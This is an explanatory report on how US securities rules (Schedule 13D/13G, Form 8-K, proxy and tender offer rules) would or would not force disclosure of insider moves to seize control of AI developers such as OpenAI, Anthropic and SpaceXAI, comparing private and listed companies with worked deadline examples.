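# How Private Ownership of AI Developers Weakens the Forced Disclosure of Moves for Control

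## What makes a company public in law, and which AI developers now are?

In the United States, a company that sells its shares to the general public takes on a lasting duty to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. In these filings it publishes its accounts, names its directors and large shareholders, and announces certain events within days. A company with this duty is called a reporting company, and any other company is private, however large. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still private in December 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became reporting companies during that year.

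Congress drew the line between public and private companies to protect investors. The line also bears on the worry that a few insiders might take control of an AI developer, and of the systems it runs, before anyone with the standing to object finds out. Some of the filings that investors rely on would expose such an attempt. These filings are forced disclosure, meaning that the law requires them whether or not the company or the insiders want to make them.

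A control move is a step that changes who can appoint the directors, remove the chief executive, amend the charter or command the company's AI systems. The charter is the company's founding document and fixes the rights of each kind of share. An insider coalition is a set of directors, executives, founders, trustees or large investors who agree to make a control move together. Neither term implies wrongdoing. For example, two investors and a founder who agree to replace a failing chief executive are an insider coalition, and they may be acting within their rights.

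The hidden window is the time from the coalition's first agreement until someone outside the coalition who could oppose the move learns of it. That person might be a director the coalition left out, a shareholder with a vote, a regulator, or an employee willing to go to a newspaper. The window can close without the public knowing. An SEC filing is therefore only one way it can close, and the absence of a filing doesn't by itself show that a move stayed hidden.

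The window consists of planning time, which runs from the first agreement to the first event that a reporting company would have to disclose, and reporting time, which runs from that event until an outside opponent learns of it. Suppose a coalition agrees on 2 March 2026 to change how the board is chosen, and the board rewrites the company's bylaws (its internal rules) on Monday 1 June. Planning time is 91 days. A reporting company usually has four business days to report such a change, so the news is out by Friday 5 June and the whole window is 95 days. At a private company, planning time is also 91 days, but no SEC deadline follows. If an outside opponent learns of the change two months later, the window is about 150 days.

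In this example private status affects only the second part, which is a fair first approximation but can be wrong in both directions. If the plan leaks in April, the window closes before any duty to report arises, and it makes no difference whether the company is private. At a listed company, an agreement among large shareholders to vote together can itself be reportable, which leaves almost no lawful planning time. A coalition that knows it will have to report may also delay the reportable step until the rest of its plan is ready, which lengthens the planning.

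### Three routes into SEC reporting

A company becomes a reporting company under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 in one of three ways. The most familiar is listing on an exchange. Section 12(b) requires a company to register any class of securities that it lists on a national exchange such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*. To register, the company files a long description of itself and its shares once and accepts continuing duties.

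Section 12(g) applies to some companies that never list their shares. It covers a company that, on the last day of its fiscal year, has total assets of more than $10 million and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders of record who are not accredited investors. An accredited investor is a person or institution that meets the SEC's tests of wealth, income or professional knowledge. The SEC gave these figures when it adapted its rules to the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012, and FindLaw's text of Rule 12g-1, current to January 2025, has the same ones. Before 2012 the limit was 500 holders of record of any kind, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so the JOBS Act quadrupled the limit for a company whose investors are all accredited.

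Much depends on who counts as a holder of record, meaning a name on the company's own share register. These names are often not those of the people whose money is at stake. Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers* explains that when customers hold shares through a broker, the register generally shows one holder for all of them. A fund that pools money from hundreds of investors to buy a slice of an AI developer likewise appears as one name. The JOBS Act also excludes from the count people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan in sales exempt from registration, which matters a great deal for a technology company that pays thousands of staff partly in stock. Rule 12g5-1, whose enforcement was the subject of an SEC staff report after the JOBS Act, does count the owners behind a registered name if the company knows, or has reason to know, that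 the form of holding exists mainly to get around the threshold. An ordinary investment fund with its own commercial reasons to exist would probably not meet that test.

The section 12(g) test is also slow to take effect, because only the number of holders on the last day of the fiscal year matters, and the company then has 120 days to register. A company with a calendar fiscal year that passed 2,000 holders in January 2026 would not have to file until 30 April 2027, nearly sixteen months later. If the number fell back below the limit before 31 December, it would not have to register. A company may also register voluntarily under section 12(g) at any time (Securities Law Blog, 2021), so a private AI developer could choose to come under the reporting rules without selling any shares.

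The remaining route is section 15(d). It covers a company that has sold securities to the public under a registration statement, the disclosure document that the Securities Act of 1933 requires for a public offering (usually Form S-1 for a first sale of shares). The company must file reports once the statement takes effect, but the SEC's rules suspend this duty in a later fiscal year if that year begins with fewer than 300 holders of record. Section 15(d) applies to bonds as well as shares. It discloses less about control than the other two routes because large shareholders must disclose their stakes only if the company has a class of shares registered under section 12. A company that had sold only registered bonds would have to report a new chief executive, but an investor could build a large stake in its shares without filing anything.

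Most companies become public by choice. A company generally starts to file after an initial public offering (IPO), a merger with a listed shell company or a direct listing, once it has decided that the benefits outweigh the costs, according to Cooley GO's *What is the 500 stockholder rule*. The exception is the section 12(g) test, which can require a company to file even if it has not chosen to go public.

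### How a very large company stays outside

None of the three routes depends on a company's valuation. Mint reported that OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion and Anthropic's May round valued it at $965 billion. Both companies were private at the time. The only measure of size in the rules is the $10 million of assets in section 12(g), which any serious AI developer exceeds almost immediately. Above that threshold, whether section 12(g) applies depends on the number and type of shareholders.

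A developer can raise nearly any sum without triggering public reporting duties. It can sell shares privately to institutions and accredited investors under Securities Act exemptions from registration, so section 15(d) doesn't apply. Section 12(b) doesn't apply either, because the developer lists no securities on an exchange. The only remaining trigger is the number of holders of record. Mint reported that OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion in total by June 2026. Spread evenly over 1,999 holders of record, that would be about $90 million each, an ordinary investment for the sovereign funds, technology companies and venture firms that invest at this level.

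Employee shares are the most likely to push a company over the 2,000-holder threshold. The count excludes these shares while employees hold them, but generally includes the people who buy them. Mint also reported that OpenAI was planning a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees could sell shares at the $852 billion valuation. A company that arranges such sales can direct the shares to a few large buyers, and it can limit resale in its share agreements. Outsiders can't easily judge how close OpenAI has come to 2,000 holders, because a company below the threshold doesn't have to publish the number.

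Other companies have made similar choices. The number of reporting companies that file on the SEC's domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework*. The SEC responded in May 2026 with proposals to make reporting cheaper, hoping that more companies would choose to report.

The holder count makes sense for the purpose Congress had in mind. Scattered shareholders can't get information from the company on their own, so the law obliges the company to inform them, whereas a fund that invests $90 million can negotiate for whatever information it wants. But the count is close to arbitrary as a test of whether outsiders should know who controls a powerful AI system, because a developer with 1,900 holders of record poses the same risk as one with 2,100.

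### The confidential draft

A private company preparing to list its shares submits a draft of its disclosure document, the S-1, to the SEC and revises it in response to staff comments, all out of public view. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025) describes how the JOBS Act of 2012 first allowed this for "emerging growth companies", smaller firms with revenue below a set ceiling, and how SEC staff extended it in 2017 to every company planning an IPO and widened it again in March 2025. The large AI developers depend on the 2017 extension. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, far above the ceiling of a little over $1.2 billion.

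A company that goes ahead with its offering must publicly file the registration statement and all its earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the presentations where it pitches the shares to investors. If there is no road show, it must file them at least 15 days before the date it requests for the statement to take effect. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* sets out this rule, and KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations* confirms that it still applies after the changes of 2025. A company that abandons its offering before the deadline doesn't have to publish the drafts.

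SpaceX, for example, filed confidentially on 1 April 2026, and its filing became public on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). For those seven weeks, only the SEC had the document. The road show began in the first week of June, so investors had it for only slightly more than the minimum 15 days beforehand.

An S-1 is valuable to anyone worried about control. SpaceX's has chapters on management, transactions between the company and its insiders, and the rights attached to each class of shares. SEC staff can read all this during the confidential stage, but their job is to check that the disclosure is adequate, and they have no mandate to warn a minority director or an employee about what they find. Until the company makes the draft public, filing it does almost nothing to shorten the time a move for control can stay hidden.

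### Where each developer stands in December 2026

| Developer | Company that reports to the SEC | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Inside a listed parent |
| Meta's AI unit | Meta | Inside a listed parent |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Inside a parent listed since June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | None | Private, with a confidential draft S-1 since June 2026 |
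| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral, DeepSeek | None at the end of 2025 | Private at the end of 2025; changes during 2026 unconfirmed |

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit have been under the reporting rules for as long as they have been part of their current parent companies. Both parents have shares with unequal votes (The Next Web, 2026). The reporting duties fall on the parent, which limits what must be disclosed about the AI unit. If a handful of executives changed who could direct DeepMind's models, Alphabet's shares, charter and board might all stay the same.

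The same now holds for xAI. It absorbed the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired it effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). All three companies were private when they merged, and Musk controlled all of them. SpaceX sold its shares at $135 and began trading on Nasdaq in June. xAI took the name SpaceXAI the following month, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceX is a full reporting company, but Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the offering, according to its prospectus.

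Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1, and gave its legal name in the notice as "Anthropic, PBC" (Anthropic, 2026). PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit. Such a company doesn't have to be listed, and Anthropic was a public benefit corporation for years while it was private. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, 171 days after the announcement, at $111.50 against an offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The record of past cases covers what its prospectus revealed about earlier changes of control.

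Four smaller developers, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral and DeepSeek, were private at the end of 2025. The first two are American start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. Even if Mistral and DeepSeek went public, they might not have to report to the SEC, since a foreign company that lists only at home can usually avoid registering in the United States.

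That leaves OpenAI as the largest developer outside the reporting rules. On 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic's notice, it published a short statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). OpenAI said it had recently submitted a draft and was announcing this because it expected the news to leak. It had not decided on timing, and said a listing might be some way off because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". The law did not require this announcement; the SEC's Rule 135, which OpenAI cited, only permits a company to give short notice of a planned offering.

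The listing has since moved back. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that he thought the company would likely be ready in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed in UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026). By 1 December the company was working towards the first half of 2027, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). A Wall Street Journal report from the same week, carried as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), also says OpenAI hopes to list in 2027. If it lists in the first half of that year, trading will begin between seven and thirteen months after the announcement of the draft.

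OpenAI didn't say what would be easier in private, and the phrase alone isn't evidence of a plan for control. The reasons may be more ordinary. Exame describes a funding round of up to $20 billion that was proving hard to fill, and investors who had cooled on AI shares. Mint reported in June that OpenAI was in talks with the Trump administration about a government stake, on terms that neither side had disclosed, and such talks are simpler without quarterly filings. But a government stake could also change who has influence over the company, and while OpenAI remains private, federal securities law sets no date by which it would have to tell its other shareholders, its staff or the public.

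Borrowing might subject OpenAI to reporting duties before it lists its shares. Exame reports that OpenAI also plans to raise money in the debt markets. If it sold bonds under a registration statement, section 15(d) would require it to report events, but its shareholders would not have to disclose their stakes. Large companies often sell bonds privately to institutions instead, and if OpenAI does the same, it will stay a private company until it lists or has too many registered shareholders.

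## Which filings would expose a control move at a listed company, and how fast?

If OpenAI's shares were already listed, a coalition inside the company might have to file a public report before it had changed anything. Shareholders who agree to use their shares jointly, and together hold more than 5% of the voting shares, have five business days to disclose who they are and what they intend. A coalition with less stock doesn't have to report the agreement itself. The first filing then usually comes from the company, within four business days after the board replaces a director or rewrites the bylaws. If the coalition needs other shareholders' votes, whoever asks for them must publish the proposal before the vote, usually some weeks ahead.

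Whether a filing comes before or after the act matters as much as the number of days. An opponent who learns of a charter change twenty days before it takes effect can ask a court to stop it. If the opponent learns of it four days afterwards, the change has to be reversed by a board that the coalition may by then control.

### When the coalition agrees

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires an investor who passes 5% of a registered class of voting shares to report the stake publicly. An investor who may seek to influence control of the company must use Schedule 13D. The deadline was ten days for more than fifty years. It is now five business days, according to the SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, a summary of the agency's 2023 reform.

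The 5% test looks at beneficial ownership, which is the power to vote or sell shares, whatever name appears on the register. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the holding listed for chief executive Dario Amodei in Anthropic's prospectus includes 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds (charitable accounts), because he can vote them. Shares that a person can obtain within 60 days also count. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao holds only 153,960 shares outright, but his listed holding is about 9.5 million because he or a trust he controls has options on the rest.

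Investors who each hold less than 5% may still have to file if they act together. Under the SEC's Rule 13d-5, holders who agree to act together in acquiring, holding, voting or selling shares form a group, and the group counts as having acquired all its members' shares on the day they agree. Two investors with 3% each can therefore owe a filing because of an unwritten agreement, even if neither buys another share. SEC guidance issued with the 2023 reform treats concerted action as enough in some circumstances, even without an express agreement. Shareholders don't form a group merely by exchanging views about a company.

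The coalition in the earlier example agreed on Monday 2 March 2026 and waited until 1 June to act. If its members held 8% of a listed company's voting shares, their Schedule 13D would be due on Monday 9 March, leaving them seven days to plan before disclosure instead of 91. Under the old ten-day rule the filing would have been due on Thursday 12 March, so in this case the reform would inform outsiders three days sooner.

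Schedule 13D also requires a coalition to reveal more than any other filing does. The members must give their names, the size of their holdings and the source of any money they used to buy shares. Item 4 requires them to state their purpose and describe any plans to change the board or management, amend the charter or bylaws, merge the company or sell its main assets. Item 6 covers their contracts and understandings about the shares. The 2023 reform made clear that this includes cash-settled derivatives, which pay out according to the share price without giving the holder any shares. The members must also attach certain written agreements, including those about acquiring control or giving proxies.

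Item 4 is the weak point because it requires a coalition to disclose only the plans it has. A coalition that hasn't settled on a plan can truthfully write that it may talk to the board about governance. If it later decides to replace the chief executive, that is a material change, and its members have two business days to amend the schedule. A decision on Friday 1 May would have to be public by Tuesday 5 May. Before the reform, the rule required only a "prompt" amendment.

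#### The short form for passive holders

Investors who don't seek control can usually file Schedule 13G, which requires them to disclose their identity and the size of their stake but not their plans. A passive investor with less than 20% has five business days to file it. Institutions such as fund managers generally have until 45 days after the end of the calendar quarter in which they pass 5%. The same deadline applies to exempt investors, a category that includes many founders and early backers who obtained their shares before the company registered them. Before the reform, according to the SEC, both groups had until 45 days after the end of the year, so an investor that passed 5% in January could wait more than thirteen months to file, compared with until mid-May now.

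A passive investor or institution that joins a coalition can no longer use the short form and must file Schedule 13D within five business days. Under Rule 13d-1(e), it may not vote its shares or buy more from the day its intent changes until ten days after it files. This restriction delays the move itself, whereas most disclosure duties let a coalition proceed while outsiders learn what it is doing.

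#### Insiders' trades

Directors, senior executives and anyone who beneficially owns more than 10% of a registered class of voting shares must report their own trades in the company's shares on Form 4 within two business days. If a group passes 10%, each member has this duty.

Form 4 is filed quickly, but outsiders can learn little from it. The insider reports the date, the number of shares and the price, and doesn't have to explain the trade. A run of purchases by three directors might come from a plan for control or from a shared belief that the shares are cheap. The form also doesn't expose a coalition whose members already have the shares they need.

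### When the company acts

Many coalitions would hold too little stock for any of this to apply. Suppose the members are four directors and an executive who own 2% between them. Their agreement in March triggers no filing. Nothing is due until the company does something it must report on Form 8-K. Reporting companies file this form after specified events, usually within four business days.

On Monday 1 June the coalition uses its board majority to carry out the whole plan. The company signs a financing agreement that gives a friendly investor the right to name two directors. The board dismisses the chief executive, appoints the investor's two nominees, and changes the bylaws so that only the chair can call a special meeting. The company has until Friday 5 June to report all of this, and can do so in one filing.

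The financing agreement falls under Item 1.01, which covers important contracts outside the ordinary course of business. The company must name the parties and describe the main terms, including the right to board seats. The item applies only to contracts the company itself enters, so it wouldn't cover a private pact among directors.

Item 5.02 requires the company to report a chief executive's departure and its date, but not the reason. When a director is appointed without a shareholder vote, the company must disclose any arrangement with other people that led to the appointment, and name those people. If the coalition promised in March to give the investor two seats, the promise should appear in this filing three months later.

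The bylaw change falls under Item 5.03, which requires the company to describe the new provision and give its effective date. This item matters because a listed company's charter usually lets the board amend the bylaws alone, so shareholders learn of the change only afterward. A charter amendment generally needs shareholder approval, so they hear about it beforehand. A coalition that can achieve its aim through either document therefore has a reason to prefer the bylaws.

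Item 5.01 covers changes of control most directly. If the board or the company's officers know that control of the company has changed, the company must identify the new controllers, explain how they got control and say how much of the voting stock they now hold. The SEC defines control as the power to direct management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or some other means, and sets no percentage threshold. Whether control has changed is obvious after a takeover by purchase, but it is a matter of judgement after a reshuffle among existing directors, and the people making that judgement may belong to the coalition.

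Item 5.07 requires the company to publish the results of a shareholder vote within four business days after the meeting ends. Shareholders already know what the vote was about, so this item rarely reveals a move. The totals can still help an opponent by showing how much support the coalition has among other shareholders.

#### The director who resigns in protest

Directors outside the coalition are the most likely to see a control move coming, and Item 5.02(a) gives them a way to make it public. The item applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement. It also applies when the company removes a director for cause.

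The company must then announce the departure, describe the circumstances that it believes led to the disagreement, and file any letter the director has written to it about them. It must give the director a copy of its account no later than the day it files, and invite a reply stating whether he or she agrees. It must file any reply within two business days of receiving it.

Suppose a director resigns by letter on Monday 1 June, objecting that the chair and the new investor agreed the board changes in secret. The company must publish the letter and its own account of the disagreement by Friday 5 June. If the director disputes that account in a reply that arrives on Monday 8 June, the company must publish the reply by Wednesday 10 June. A coalition that controls the company can't lawfully withhold the director's letter or reply, though it can choose the wording of the company's account.

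This route depends on a director being willing to resign and put the real reason in writing. A director who loses a vote and stays on the board triggers no filing, and neither does one who resigns and cites family reasons. Still, this is the Form 8-K item most likely to reveal the agreement behind a board's actions, since the other items mostly cover the actions themselves.

### When notice has to come first

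The SEC's rules require disclosure of some steps while there is still time to object. These steps all need shareholders' votes or shares, or give control of the board to someone who has just bought a large stake.

#### A vote at a meeting

Most shareholders of a listed company vote by proxy, meaning they authorise someone else to cast their votes. Anyone who asks for proxies must generally first publish a proxy statement. The statement must include the text or substance of any proposed charter amendment and the reasons for it. If the vote is on directors, it must also describe the candidates and their dealings with the company.

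For anything beyond routine business, the company must also file a preliminary proxy statement with the SEC at least ten calendar days before it sends the final one to shareholders. State law also requires notice of the meeting, at least ten days in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. A charter amendment therefore becomes public at least 20 days before the vote. The gap is often longer. For instance, a company that posts its proxy materials online and sends shareholders only a notice must send that notice at least 40 days before the meeting.

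#### Written consent

Shareholders can act without a meeting by signing a written consent if the charter allows it. A few holders with a majority of the votes can then approve a charter amendment in an afternoon, possibly without asking anyone else for support. Without a further rule, the other shareholders might not learn of the amendment until it was in force.

In this case, the SEC's Regulation 14C requires the company to send an information statement to the shareholders who were not asked for their consent, at least 20 calendar days before the action can take effect. The statement has much the same content as a proxy statement. The company must also file a preliminary version at least ten calendar days before sending the final one, so the amendment is public for about 30 days before it takes effect.

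That is more warning than a meeting guarantees, but it comes later in the decision. The majority has usually signed by the time the other shareholders hear of the proposal, so they can't vote it down. They can still sue, sell their shares or complain in public. At SpaceX, where Musk has most of the votes, the other shareholders could learn from an information statement what was about to happen, but they couldn't vote to block it.

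#### A new board majority without a vote

A buyer can also take over a board by agreement. Say an investor buys a founder's 30% stake in a private sale, and as part of the deal most of the directors agree to resign and appoint the investor's candidates in their place. The shareholders don't vote on the change, because the remaining directors can fill the vacancies.

Rule 14f-1 applies if the new directors will form a majority and are taking their seats under an arrangement with someone who has acquired more than 5% of the voting shares. The company must file a statement with the SEC and send it to shareholders at least ten days before any of the new directors takes office, giving roughly the same information about them as a proxy statement would. The rule doesn't cover a coalition that changes the majority without such a purchase, for example by persuading directors to retire one after another.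 The company must report each of those changes under Item 5.02, after it happens.

#### A tender offer

In a tender offer, a bidder invites all shareholders to sell their shares at a stated price by a stated date. A bidder that would end up with more than 5% must file a Schedule TO with the SEC on the day the offer opens, disclosing its identity, the source of its money and its plans for the company. Under Rule 14e-1, the offer must stay open for at least 20 business days, and for at least ten more business days after any change in price. The target's board has ten business days to tell shareholders whether it recommends the offer.

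A tender offer is therefore a poor way to seek control in secret. It also can't by itself give a bidder control of a company whose founders hold special votes. According to figures from Financial Express, a bidder who bought every Class A share in Anthropic, the kind sold to the public, would still have only 49.9% of the general shareholder vote.

### The 5% test applied to Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's listing allows the group rule to be tested on real holdings. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share has one vote, while a single Class F share has 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that this general vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested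 trustees, elects the other four through its own special share. Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a controlled company, which exempts it from some of the exchange's governance rules but not from any of the SEC filings.

On 30 September 2026 each founder held between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, counting options and shares under proxy, and planned to sell 3,378,378 of them in the offering. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares, exactly seven times that number, which indicates that the sales went ahead as planned. Each founder therefore kept between 238 and 242 million shares. Financial Express puts this at 3.2% of the class, which implies about 7.5 billion Class A shares. The underwriters also bought another 147 million shares under their option. If the 3.2% figure excludes those, the total is nearer 7.65 billion and each founder has a little over 3.1%.

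| Founders acting together | Class A shares held | Share of Class A | Share of the general vote from these shares | Enough to direct the Class F vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 240 million | 3.1% | 1.6% | No |
| Two | 479 million | 6.3% | 3.1% | No |
| Three | 719 million | 9.4% | 4.7% | No |
| Four | 959 million | 12.5% | 6.3% | Yes, on ordinary matters |
| Seven | 1,678 million | 21.9% | 10.9% | Yes |

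Any two founders together are above the 5% threshold, though no founder is above it alone. Anthropic's total number of Class A shares is an estimate from rounded percentages, but the result is reliable, because two founders would fall below 5% only if the total were more than about 9.5 billion. Reaching 5% would be much harder for an outsider, who would need about 380 million shares, worth some $34 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November.

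If two founders agreed on Monday 7 December 2026 to vote their Class A shares together for a new slate of directors, they would form a group, and their Schedule 13D would be due on Monday 14 December. Having owned the shares since before the listing wouldn't excuse them from filing it, because the rule treats a new group as acquiring its members' shares on the day it forms.

#### Would a filing for Founder LLC already cover them?

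A 5% ownership filing probably wouldn't expose a control move made through Anthropic's Class F share, and there may be no such filing. The 5% test applies to registered classes of voting shares. Anthropic listed its Class A shares, but the Class F share is unlisted and has one holder, so Anthropic wouldn't normally have to register it. Unless that share can be converted into Class A shares, Founder LLC on its own has no stake that counts towards the test.

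The founders might nevertheless decide that their membership of Founder LLC also makes them a group in the Class A shares. They were due to sign its agreement shortly before the registration statement took effect on 18 November, so they could probably report as exempt investors on Schedule 13G. It would be due 45 days after the end of the quarter, extended to 16 February 2027 because of a weekend and a public holiday. A joint Schedule 13G would show seven people with about 22% of the class. It wouldn't include a plan that two or three of them had since made, because filers don't have to disclose plans on that form.

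If the Founder LLC agreement doesn't bind the two founders' Class A votes, a later pact that does is a new agreement about those shares, and the safer reading is that it needs its own Schedule 13D. According to Financial Express, each founder keeps individual control of his or her Class A shares. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarises the final prospectus, reports that the founders need not vote those shares the same way as the Class F share. A lawyer for the founders could argue that they already belonged to a reported group and acquired nothing new by making a narrower pact, but that argument looks weak on these facts.

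#### How well the test tracks power

For Anthropic, the 5% test is a poor guide to who could carry out a control move. Two founders would have to file even though their Class A shares give them only about 3% of the general vote. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F share on any ordinary issue. Together with their own shares, that would give the four about 56% of the general vote. Yet if they agreed only on how to cast the Class F share, they could argue that their agreement involved no registered shares and required no Schedule 13D. That argument would be hard to sustain if they then voted their Class A shares the same way, as they surely would.

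Even those four could fill only three of the seven board seats. A coalition that wanted a majority would need the trustees, who act through a share that isn't listed either. The test also ignores non-voting shares, which excludes Amazon and Google. Zinner gives their stakes as 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, but they hold Class N shares, which have no general vote.

The group rule also applies only to agreements to buy, hold, vote or sell shares. If two founders agree, as executives, to change which staff can give instructions to Claude, that agreement doesn't require them to file a Schedule 13D, however many shares they hold.

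### Did any of these rules change in 2026?

The SEC's May 2026 proposals to make reporting cheaper mainly concern regular reports and share offerings. A proposal of 5 May would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter (Milbank, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). Two weeks later the SEC proposed to make registered offerings easier and to extend lighter disclosure rules to most public companies (Baker McKenzie, *United States SEC proposes significant public offering reforms*, 2026). The smallest companies would also get more time to file their regular reports.

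Neither proposal is aimed at the deadlines for reporting stakes or sudden events, but the move to half-yearly reports could still delay disclosure. If a company fails to file a Form 8-K, or decides that an event didn't need one, its officers and auditors still have to consider what to disclose in the next regular report. With half-yearly reporting, that report could come up to three months later.

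There is no sign that the SEC changed the Schedule 13D and 13G deadlines in 2026. It is less certain that Form 8-K, the proxy rules and the tender offer rules are unchanged, so anyone relying on those deadlines should check the current text.

### The deadlines

| Step | Filing | Who files | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the step takes effect** | | | |
| Shareholders vote on a charter change at a meeting | Proxy statement | Whoever asks for the votes | Before asking for proxies; preliminary version at least 10 calendar days before the final one goes out |
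| Majority holders approve a charter change by written consent | Information statement | The company | At least 20 calendar days before the change takes effect; preliminary version at least 10 calendar days before that |
| A buyer of more than 5% gets a board majority by arrangement, without a shareholder meeting | Rule 14f-1 statement | The company | At least 10 days before the new directors take office |
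| A bidder offers to buy shares from all holders | Schedule TO | The bidder | The day the offer opens; the offer stays open for at least 20 business days |
| **After the step** | | | |
| An investor or group passes 5% and may seek influence over control | Schedule 13D | The investor or group | 5 business days (10 calendar days before the 2023 reform) |
| The group's plans or holdings change materially | Amended Schedule 13D | The group | 2 business days |
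| A passive investor passes 5% | Schedule 13G | The investor | 5 business days |
| An institution or exempt investor passes 5% | Schedule 13G | The investor | Generally 45 days after the end of the quarter |
| A director, senior executive or holder of more than 10% trades shares | Form 4 | The insider | 2 business days |
| The company signs an important contract outside ordinary business | Form 8-K, Item 1.01 | The company | 4 business days |
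| Control of the company changes | Form 8-K, Item 5.01 | The company | 4 business days |
| A director or senior executive leaves or joins | Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | The company | 4 business days; a departing director's reply within 2 business days of receipt |
| The board amends the bylaws | Form 8-K, Item 5.03 | The company | 4 business days |
| Shareholders vote | Form 8-K, Item 5.07 | The company | 4 business days after the meeting ends |

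## What can insiders at a listed developer still do without a filing?

Four directors of a listed AI developer can spend months planning to dismiss its chief executive, and no SEC filing is required until they do it. Filing deadlines start with events such as a dismissal, a signed contract, or an agreement covering more than 5% of a registered class of shares, and a coalition can do much of its work before any such event. Some control moves never involve one of these events, because the coalition acts through unlisted shares or the company's ordinary chain of command. A fair comparison between private and listed developers therefore has to recognize that listed ones are partly opaque too.

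### Planning inside the boardroom

Company law protects directors left out of a coalition better than securities law does. A Delaware board can act at a meeting, which all directors are generally entitled to know about in advance, or by written consent, which every director must sign. So a coalition with four of seven seats can't lawfully dismiss the chief executive without the other three learning that a meeting is due. But bylaws often allow a special meeting at a day's notice or less, and Delaware law doesn't generally require the notice to state the meeting's purpose.

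Suppose the coalition first agreed on its plan on 2 March 2026 and sent notice of a meeting and its purpose on Sunday 31 May, the day before the meeting. The other directors would have one day to respond. The hidden window would end with that notice, because they could then oppose the move. It would have lasted 90 days, the same as at a private Delaware company. The Form 8-K due on 5 June would affect only how soon shareholders and the public found out.

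Even then they might not learn much, because the company needn't say why the chief executive has gone. Any reason it gives mustn't mislead investors. The rule that makes a company publish a departing director's letter of protest doesn't cover officers, so a dismissed chief executive who has no board seat can't use it. The company may also delay reporting a new senior officer until it announces the appointment some other way, which lets a coalition line up a successor quietly.

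### Gathering votes

Shareholders who together hold less than 5% can agree on anything without filing a Schedule 13D. At a company of Anthropic's size, a stake just under that threshold would be worth more than $30 billion. Large investment managers must list their holdings every quarter on Form 13F, so a fund's part of such a stake would eventually become public, but the form wouldn't show that the fund had agreed to vote with anyone.

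Under Rule 14a-2(b)(2) of the proxy rules, anyone not acting for the company can ask up to ten shareholders for their proxies without publishing a proxy statement. Where ownership is scattered, ten shareholders have few of the votes, but at a company with a few dominant founders and investors they might have most of them. An investor with 2% could telephone nine others who hold 30% between them and file nothing while their answers were noncommittal. Under the group rule, however, the investor and those who agreed to join would owe a Schedule 13D once their combined stake passed 5%. They would still avoid the proxy statement, which would have set out their proposal before they collected any votes.

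Long-standing founders have a further advantage as exempt investors, who can use the short Schedule 13G because of how they obtained their shares, whatever they now intend to do with them. Only passive investors and institutions must switch to Schedule 13D when their intent changes. A founder who has held 20% since before the listing could decide tomorrow to replace the board and still file Schedule 13G, which doesn't require holders to disclose their plans. The founder would lose this treatment by buying more than 2% of the class within twelve months or by forming a new group with other holders. Elon Musk would probably have qualified at SpaceX, with a first filing due in mid-August 2026, two months after the shares began trading.

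### How long listed companies have kept control contests quiet

The best evidence on stakes concerns hedge funds that buy into a company to change it. *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav, Jackson and Jiang, 2013) studied about 2,000 Schedule 13D filings by such funds, all made when they still had ten days to file after crossing 5%. The median fund disclosed a stake of a little over 6%, and this figure didn't rise over the years studied. Even funds that waited the full ten days did a disproportionate share of their buying on the day they crossed 5% and the day after.

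This suggests that the filing delay after 5% rarely hid a stake large enough to control a company, and that halving the delay in 2023 probably revealed little additional stock. The study is less informative about insiders, who may already own all the shares they need. It also doesn't measure how long a fund had been planning before it reached 5%, a hidden period that no filing deadline shortens.

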